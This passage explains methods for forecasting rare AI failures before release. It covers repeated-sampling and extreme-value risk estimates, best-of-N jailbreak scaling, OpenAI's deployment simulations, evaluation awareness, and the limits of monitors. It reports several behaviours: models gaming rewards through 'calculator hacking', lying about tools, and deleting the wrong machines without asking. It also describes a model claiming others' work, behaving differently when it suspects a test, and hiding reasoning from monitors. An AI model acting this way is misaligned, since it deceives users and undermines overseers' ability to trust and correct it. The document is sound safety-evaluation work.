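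Finally, a single prompt can produce both good and bad answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced an answer that graders considered more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and for one of the four, only about half the answers were bad. Because the card counts prompts rather than answers, readers can't calculate from it how often a user would get a harmful answer.

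### Asking the same question ten thousand times

The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that the model produces a given bad behaviour when it answers that input once. This probability can be low without being zero because language models generate text partly at random.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without using any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer, it helped with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

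These increases may be partly due to grading errors. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. If the model answers each request 10,000 times, the grader will flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer is harmless. Angell and colleagues recognise that their grader can make mistakes. An error rate too small to matter in an ordinary test can account for most of an estimate of rare events, so someone needs to read the answers behind the smallest probabilities.

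Elicitation probabilities are useful because they distinguish between inputs that a test recording only success or failure would treat the same. Of two inputs that the model refused the first time, one may have a 1% chance of working next time and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Forecasting the worst input

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use that variation to forecast failures. Their method uses a few hundred inputs to estimate the highest elicitation probability among many thousands of inputs from the same source.

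1. Draw *m* inputs, for example 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each is. The highest of 1,000 stands for the top 1/1,000 of inputs, the second highest for the top 2/1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of its rarity on the other.
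5. Extend the line to the top 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The double logarithm spreads the probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, over the whole number line, and higher probabilities still get higher scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, in which the share of inputs above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. The logarithm of that share therefore falls in a straight line. They support the assumption with an analogy to how models improve during training and with plots of their data, but they don't prove it.

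Let *S* be the share of inputs that score above *ψ*. The line is

ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative because high scores are rare. For the top 1/*n* of inputs, *S* = 1/*n*. If *Q* is the score at that point, then

−ln *n* = *aQ* + *b*, so *Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−*Q*)). The paper's final formula has ln *n* − *b* instead of ln *n* + *b*, which appears to be a sign error because it doesn't follow from the previous step.

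Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% among 100 inputs and 1% among 1,000. These two points are enough to draw a line, although the real method uses ten.

| Number of inputs | −ln *p* | Score | Top elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 12.9% (forecast) |

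Each tenfold increase in inputs adds about 0.41 to the score, which divides −ln *p* by 1.5. The forecast at 100,000 inputs is about 13%. Assuming that the probability kept growing tenfold at each step, as it did at the first, would have given a forecast of 100%. The formula with the misprinted sign would give 99%.

The same line gives forecasts of three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* inputs, as in the table. The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every input once. This risk can be high even when each input looks safe. For example, if 100,000 inputs each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

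### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 inputs, then checked the forecasts against the actual results. To save money, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers.

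They compared their method with a simpler one, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The many typical inputs therefore determine its forecast for the few extreme ones.

| Forecast | Average error, straight line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
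| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 inputs to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all settings, 72% were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous here than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that it should have fixed.

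Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was a factor of 47, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so a miss may have meant forecasting one in a billion when the true probability was one in a million, which might not affect a decision. But a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be bad, and the method as published gives no margin of error.

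In a smaller test that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 inputs and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which at least one input in the larger sample produced that information more than half the time, though none in the small sample had.

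They also tested for misbehaviour without a hostile user. A model wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On single questions, the worst-case forecasts had about half the average error of the log-normal method. When the researchers combined questions into groups of ten, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may also be weak evidence of what it would do in a real job.

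Forecasts can also help direct red-teaming. Jones and colleagues considered a tester choosing between many attacks from a cheap model and fewer from a better one. Their forecasts were right about which option would be more productive 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often correct. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

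### When the inputs change

In all these experiments, the test inputs and the later inputs came from the same source. After a real release, people find new uses for the model, and its new abilities attract questions that nobody asked the previous model. Jones and colleagues suggest using data from past use or a small trial release, but did not test what happens when the inputs shift. They also did not test forecasts at the scale of a full release. Their largest forecasts covered 500,000 inputs, and extending the line to billions assumes that it stays straight over an untested range.

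Small changes in the wording of a harmful request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In one case, the probability that Qwen2.5 7B would give a harmful answer rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the most effective rewording. A developer that tests only one wording of each request could therefore badly misjudge the risk from other wordings.

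Testing many wordings restores some predictability. Angell and colleagues measured all 7,725 rewordings and used 30% of them to forecast the worst case in the other 70%. The forecast was close to the actual result. But they split the collection at random, which probably put different wordings of the same request on both sides. A request that nobody had thought of would be a harder test.

Hostile users cause a different problem because they choose their inputs. In the worked example, only one input in 100,000 has a 13% chance of success, so an ordinary user is unlikely to send it. An attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly, and has about an even chance of success within five tries. The forecast worst-query risk is still useful here because it estimates what a long search might find. The aggregate risk is much less useful because it assumes that the model answers each input only once.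 Neither covers an attacker who studies the refusals and invents a kind of input that the original source would never have produced.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tackle the simpler case of an attacker who just keeps trying. They make *n* attempts on each harmful request and fit a curve to the spread of success rates, since some requests are much easier than others. If *A* is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in *n* attempts, they predict the share after *N* attempts as

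1 − (1 − *A*)(*n*/*N*)^*α*,

where *α* comes from the fitted curve. For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, about 84% should have succeeded after 1,000.

They tested this with 159 requests, three automated attackers, two target models and two graders. When they used 100 attempts to predict the results of 1,000, they were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The usual method was off by 12.04 points, because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. The ranking of attackers also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attacker was weaker than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

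Extrapolating more than tenfold is less reliable, though. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates on medium-sized open models did not follow a single power law as attempts increased. With only 400 prompts, the few hardest ones determined the far end of the curve. To predict the success rate at a million attempts, a developer would need many more prompts, and probably measurements at tens of thousands of attempts to check the shape of the curve.

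### Cheaper ways to measure small probabilities

Measuring a one-in-10,000 probability by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single input. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested as a next step. Angell's team alters the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collects harmful answers from it, and then corrects for how much more likely that version was than the original to give them.

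For instance, the unsafe version might give a harmful answer 20% of the time and be 2,000 times as likely as the real model to give each of those answers. The real model's probability of giving a harmful answer is then 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 tries, the unsafe version would produce about 100 harmful answers, while the real model would probably produce none. In experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an external evaluator who can only send messages can't use it. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering.

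Another approach breaks a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A one-in-a-million failure can result from six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, a program keeps the cases that came closest to failure, makes variations on them and continues. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to the internal states of very small models and estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also adapts methods from statistical physics and chemistry. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the "failure" was only the choice of a particular word or word fragment, so the work is still some way from predicting whether an AI agent will delete a customer's files.

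Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are considered worse. When the two counted about equally, their method did better than its strongest rival on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the rival could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer should decide how it will score such estimates before seeing them, or it may choose the method that makes its model look safest.

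### Failures that nobody has found

All these methods need someone to name the failure first. A developer also wants to know how much it has missed altogether, and a technique from wartime codebreaking can partly answer this. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this kind of problem while trying to break Germany's Enigma ciphers. They estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as *s*/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations so far and *s* is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

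Suppose the pharmacy chain's trial run of 100,000 answers contains 40 failures of 15 different kinds, six of which occurred only once. Each of those six failures is of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 39, so about 6/40, or 15%, of further failures should be of a kind not seen in the trial. As a share of all answers, that is about six in 100,000, or about 120 a month if the chain receives two million questions a month.

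*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes this calculation for deciding when to release software. The paper calls *s*/*n* an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In a simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29.3%, slightly above the true 27.7%. The estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of individual runs, so a developer who treated a single estimate as a guaranteed upper bound would be wrong nearly half the time. With 100 reports, the proportion rose to 89%.

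The estimate also requires observations that resemble random draws from what users will do. Red-teamers search where they expect to find something, and an automated attacker follows up its successes, so *s*/*n* calculated from their findings estimates their own chance of finding something new, not the public's. Software testers use this estimate to decide when a program that feeds random inputs to other software has stopped finding new bugs. A developer with several automated attackers could give the next batch of attempts to the one most likely to find something new. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* proposes a similar method for choosing among experts. But to estimate what users will encounter, the developer needs inputs in roughly the proportions users will send them, and the closest it has before release is users' past conversations with older models.

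## Simulating a release with earlier conversations

OpenAI uses people's past conversations with older models to forecast how a new one will behave. In a deployment simulation, a candidate model writes replies to those conversations, and the developer counts how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and checks its forecasts for three models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's own staff ran the study, but they published enough figures for readers to see where the forecasts were wrong.

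### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4.

1. Researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, after a program has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
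3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list, freeze the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a grading model count the cases. The share of replies that it flags is the predicted rate.
5. After the release, the same graders read real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers check whether they missed a kind of misbehaviour, whether they were right about which rates would rise or fall, and how close their predicted rates were.

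Each simulation covers only one reply, because the user's next message in the original conversation responded to what GPT-5.2 had written. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves when it answers conversations from GPT-5.2's users. They use this rate as their forecast of GPT-5.4's rate after release. If the forecast is *p* and the actual rate is *a*, the multiplicative error is the larger of *p*/*a* and *a*/*p*, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the pharmacy chain predicts three dosing mistakes per 100,000 answers, the error is 2 whether the actual rate is six per 100,000 or 1.5.

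Ratios suit rare events because an error of five cases per 100,000 hardly matters for a failure that happens 300 times per 100,000, but matters a lot for one that happens once. A ratio is zero or undefined when one of the counts is zero, so the researchers estimate each rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of flagged replies and *N* is the total. If none of 200,000 replies are flagged, the estimated rate is about 0.25 per 100,000.

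### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The researchers left out conversations from business customers, OpenAI employees and outside software that calls the models directly, as well as any with an attached file.

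They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI forbids or treats as harmful, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing search results.

The researchers registered a first set of predictions in early March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, more than six weeks after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April set. The team could not have adjusted those predictions to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered without mentioning the update.

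The April predictions ranged from nearly perfect to very wrong, as these six categories show. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
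| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all three models. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster who copied the previous model's rates would probably get a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

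### Three hypotheses and their results

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses. To test the first two, they scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome:

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*

Here *p* is the forecast, and *K* of the *N* real replies turned out to be misbehaviour. A lower score is better.

Contrary to the prediction, the simulation did not beat "no change". It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Excluding the fabricated facts category would have put the simulation ahead, although most of its gains came from its excellent forecast for lying about tools. The April analysis at first favoured the simulation because someone had typed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Since correcting that one number reversed the result, the comparison doesn't settle much about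 which method is better.

**The simulation will beat OpenAI's existing test.** Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and it covers nine of the categories. Its scores aren't rates, so the researchers converted them by fitting a line for each category to the scores and actual rates of three earlier models, which makes a fairly weak baseline. The simulation did better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts they made before the release, the result was not significant (p = 0.13).

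GPT-5.4 was predicted to show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about three replies per 100,000, and the audit of real conversations found none. The conclusion assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

### Predicting which rates will rise

The simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The cases span three releases and include only the nine categories that both methods can measure, and only instances where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Nine of the 13 came from the two earlier releases, for which the researchers made their predictions after those models had been released.

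Without the 1.5 threshold, the gap shrinks to 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the older test. Three of the older test's six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Leaving out extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the older test in seven. The simulation still did better, and it has the advantage of detecting changes where a fixed test no longer finds failures. But 13 cases are too few to show how large that advantage is.

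The simulation also compares better with a forecast of "no change" when the same threshold is applied. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the nine that changed less. A developer can't apply this threshold before a release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change. However, someone who always predicts "no change" can never warn of an increase. A developer that wants such warnings may reasonably prefer a method that is sometimes wrong about stable rates but can detect a tripling, as the simulation did for lying about tools.

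### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behavior that OpenAI named calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. This could lead someone to believe that an answer came from a source when the model had only done a calculation. OpenAI classes the behavior as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training by a trick instead of doing what its developers intended.

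Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period they studied. They later had GPT-5.1 respond to conversations from GPT-5's users and ran their automated audit on the replies. The audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The behavior first appeared with that model, so the simulation revealed a new failure without needing examples of it in the old conversations.

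The researchers already knew about the problem when they ran this audit, and the behaviour was fairly common. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence that the audit can find new failures. Someone would have to plant several unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, some rare, to learn how many the audit misses.

The simulation did much worse at forecasting how often the same behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, when it more than tripled.

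OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included an early estimate for calculator hacking. OpenAI concluded from its estimates as a whole that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misbehaviour, especially in the most worrying categories. Calculator hacking isn't among the most dangerous failures, so missing the increase in it doesn't show that the release was a mistake. But the same method could miss an equally large increase in a more dangerous failure.

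### Why the forecasts were wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people's conversations change after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. If the simulated product were perfect, the resulting rate, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) in the notation above, would match GPT-5.4's actual rate, apart from chance. Any difference between *r*(5.4 → 5.4) and *r*(5.4 → 5.2) beyond chance comes from the change in conversations, since the model and the simulated product are the same in both.

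The largest errors came mostly from the simulated product. With a perfect copy of the real product, the biggest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed that mismatch. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, but they can't stop people from changing what they ask. Errors from the simulation and from changes in what people ask can also cancel out, so fixing one may make some forecasts worse.

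Rates also change while a single model is in use. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week during one model's release than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. The researchers used conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones would probably have given better forecasts.

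The improved software didn't remove all the bias. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations. Chance could explain some of the gaps, but not several others. Comparing two simulated models avoids part of this problem. If the simulation makes both look half as deceptive as they are, it still correctly shows which is more deceptive.

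### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. It can make a safety test misleading, because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. In the Astra system card, OpenAI notes that a model may instead be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment where nothing it does matters. OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

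Real conversations should make a test harder to recognise, and Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- **Detection.** They showed a fresh copy of the model a complete exchange and asked whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of exchanges from every ordinary test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.
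- **Stated awareness.** A second program looked for places where the model's written reasoning said that someone was testing its alignment. This occurred in between 1.2% and 26.8% of exchanges in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.
- **Metagaming.** This means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model's work. It occurred in 62% and 76% of exchanges in the two groups, compared with 0.12% in real use.

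On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

These results are strong evidence that ordinary tests look artificial, but weaker evidence about candidate models. GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in the conversations it was continuing, while a candidate model has to continue from an older model's replies and might notice the difference.

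Evaluation awareness can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which it rose from 2% in an early version of a model to 20.6% in a late one. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra stated such awareness in 41.1% of its samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of its samples at the same high setting.

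In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the models that had originally done the work. OpenAI gives less weight to the last figure because it comes from a mixture of models. OpenAI also found almost the same rate of metagaming in real and simulated use, which suggests that Astra may be more likely to suspect a test in any setting. Still, we can't assume that simulations of every later model will match real use as closely as they did for GPT-5.2.

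### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent's work is harder to replay than a chatbot's text replies because the agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, databases and websites. The files may have since changed or been deleted, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

OpenAI therefore has another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate asks to read a file or contact a server, this tool simulator writes a plausible response. Williams and colleagues gave the simulator four aids:

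- the original conversation, so that it can repeat the same result for the same command, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands that don't need outside systems
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses
- permission to read from network services, but not to change anything on them

To measure realism, researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference when the simulator had all four aids. A more capable candidate might.

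The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, chosen at random from those whose code they could restore. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, it misbehaved at about the same rate as it had in reality. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 on the same tasks in most categories, and OpenAI knew this before releasing GPT-5.5.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has published results from deployment simulations with each major release since GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 card gave them as percentages of acceptable replies, such as 99.9534% for harassment. *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade*, a commentary on that release, dismissed the whole table with "four nines, we get it". Percentages this close to 100 make large relative changes look small. The share of replies containing hate more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but this appears as a fall in acceptable replies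 from 99.982% to 99.961%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicts that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment rule if no filter or other protection stopped them. OpenAI warned that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI thought this might be a side effect of removing personal details from the conversations.

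OpenAI grades a model's misbehaviour in internal coding work from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or turning off a monitoring system. In the GPT-5.5 simulation, level 3 behaviour occurred in about 0.01% of tasks, the same rate as for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 showed more minor misbehaviour. People then sorted most of the flagged cases into recurring patterns. In one, the model treated existing work as its own, and in another, it acted when the user had only asked a question.

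OpenAI never properly scored the chat forecasts on the GPT-5.5 card. By the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison impossible. This weakens the main argument for stating rates in advance, which is that people can check them later. OpenAI could avoid the problem by running the old graders alongside the new ones for one more release.

The GPT-5.6 card reports a forecast that roughly came true. The simulation of coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff began using the model. In one case, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them without asking. Some of the simulated tasks came from staff already using a nearly finished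 version of Sol, which made this forecast easier than one based only on the previous model's work.

For chat, OpenAI predicted that Sol would conceal uncertainty roughly 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work roughly 30% less often. It tested many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, and its threshold was lenient enough that up to one in ten comparisons would look significant even if nothing had changed. An occasional false result is therefore likely.

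Astra did better than Sol in simulation. On the same coding tasks, graders gave Astra 34 level 3 flags and Sol 73. Astra also showed minor misbehaviour on fewer tasks (13.6%, compared with 19.5% for Sol), though it looked for passwords and other credentials more often. Astra was more suspicious of being tested, so OpenAI also compared the models on only those tasks where neither had shown any sign of suspecting a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This makes it less likely that Astra was behaving well only for the test, but it may have had suspicions that it didn't write down. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass the tests.

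### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only a developer has its users' recent conversations, so outsiders can't run the same simulation. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People agreed to have these conversations published in return for free access to older ChatGPT models.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent private data. The WildChat simulations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

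*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking when it answered the old conversations, about as often as in real use. An outside auditor with early access to the model might therefore have found the problem before the release.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was much larger for concealed uncertainty, because a grader that can't see what the model was unsure about has little to compare the model's answer with.

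WildChat is much less useful for simulating agents. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories that depend most on tools or long tasks as in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A public collection of recent, longer tasks would help, but people would have to agree to publish their files and code as well as their questions.

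A shared set of conversations also lets auditors compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 as a judge to flag anything misaligned. Their ranking of the models nearly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing conversations that provoke serious misbehaviour (a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models in both rankings). This could mean that everyday failures predict dangerous ones, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday failures too. Sheahan and Carroll also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

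### Limits of the method

Like any random sample of ordinary use, a simulation will usually miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation. This would make better use of each simulated reply, but it requires some idea of where the rare failures are.

Extra sampling can't reveal new uses of the model or attacks that someone invents after the release. The method worked reasonably well within the GPT-5 series partly because each model was much like the one before. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence that it would work if a model's capabilities or access suddenly increased.

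The predicted rates also depend on the graders, and using the same graders before and after a release can hide their mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies both times, the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real cases that people had labelled level 3. Over ten runs of each case, the monitor caught 97.6%. On 63 borderline cases, it caught 69%.

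OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had thought of. The monitor still rated 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases rated at levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed most cases of a new and serious problem even though the monitor had detected something wrong.

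Many of the graders need to read the model's reasoning, because it's hard to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake by the answer alone. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and that Astra can more easily control what it writes there. Flags may therefore have fallen between Sol and Astra partly because misbehaviour was harder to see. This is a bigger worry for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor research, than for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI says are usually visible without the reasoning.

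Finally, outsiders have to trust OpenAI for both the forecasts and the outcomes, because the conversations are private. The conversations also represent only some users, since the chat study excluded businesses and people who don't share their data. External evaluators working inside a company could check more of the work by keeping a copy of the predictions, grading a random sample of real conversations after the release, and publishing the forecast errors without publishing what anyone wrote.

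## Asking forecasters what a new model can do and what harm may follow

A deployment simulation can estimate how often an email agent will obey instructions hidden in a message, but not whether criminals will send such messages, how many customers will lose money, or when a later model will be able to do something no model has done before. For these questions, a developer can ask people to weigh the evidence and state a probability, a practice known as judgmental forecasting. Researchers have tried it on several dangers of AI, and some of the outcomes are now known. The forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match expert virologists on a test, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

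### From a worry to a score

Suppose the company is worried that criminals will hijack its email agent. Nobody could score a prediction about that, because people would disagree afterwards about whether it had happened. The company needs to specify an event, a threshold, a deadline and a judge. The judge should be an outsider, because the company could avoid a "yes" by not investigating. The company might ask, "Within 90 days of launch, will hidden instructions have made the agent send at least 100 customers' private emails to strangers, according to an outside security firm that can read our logs?"

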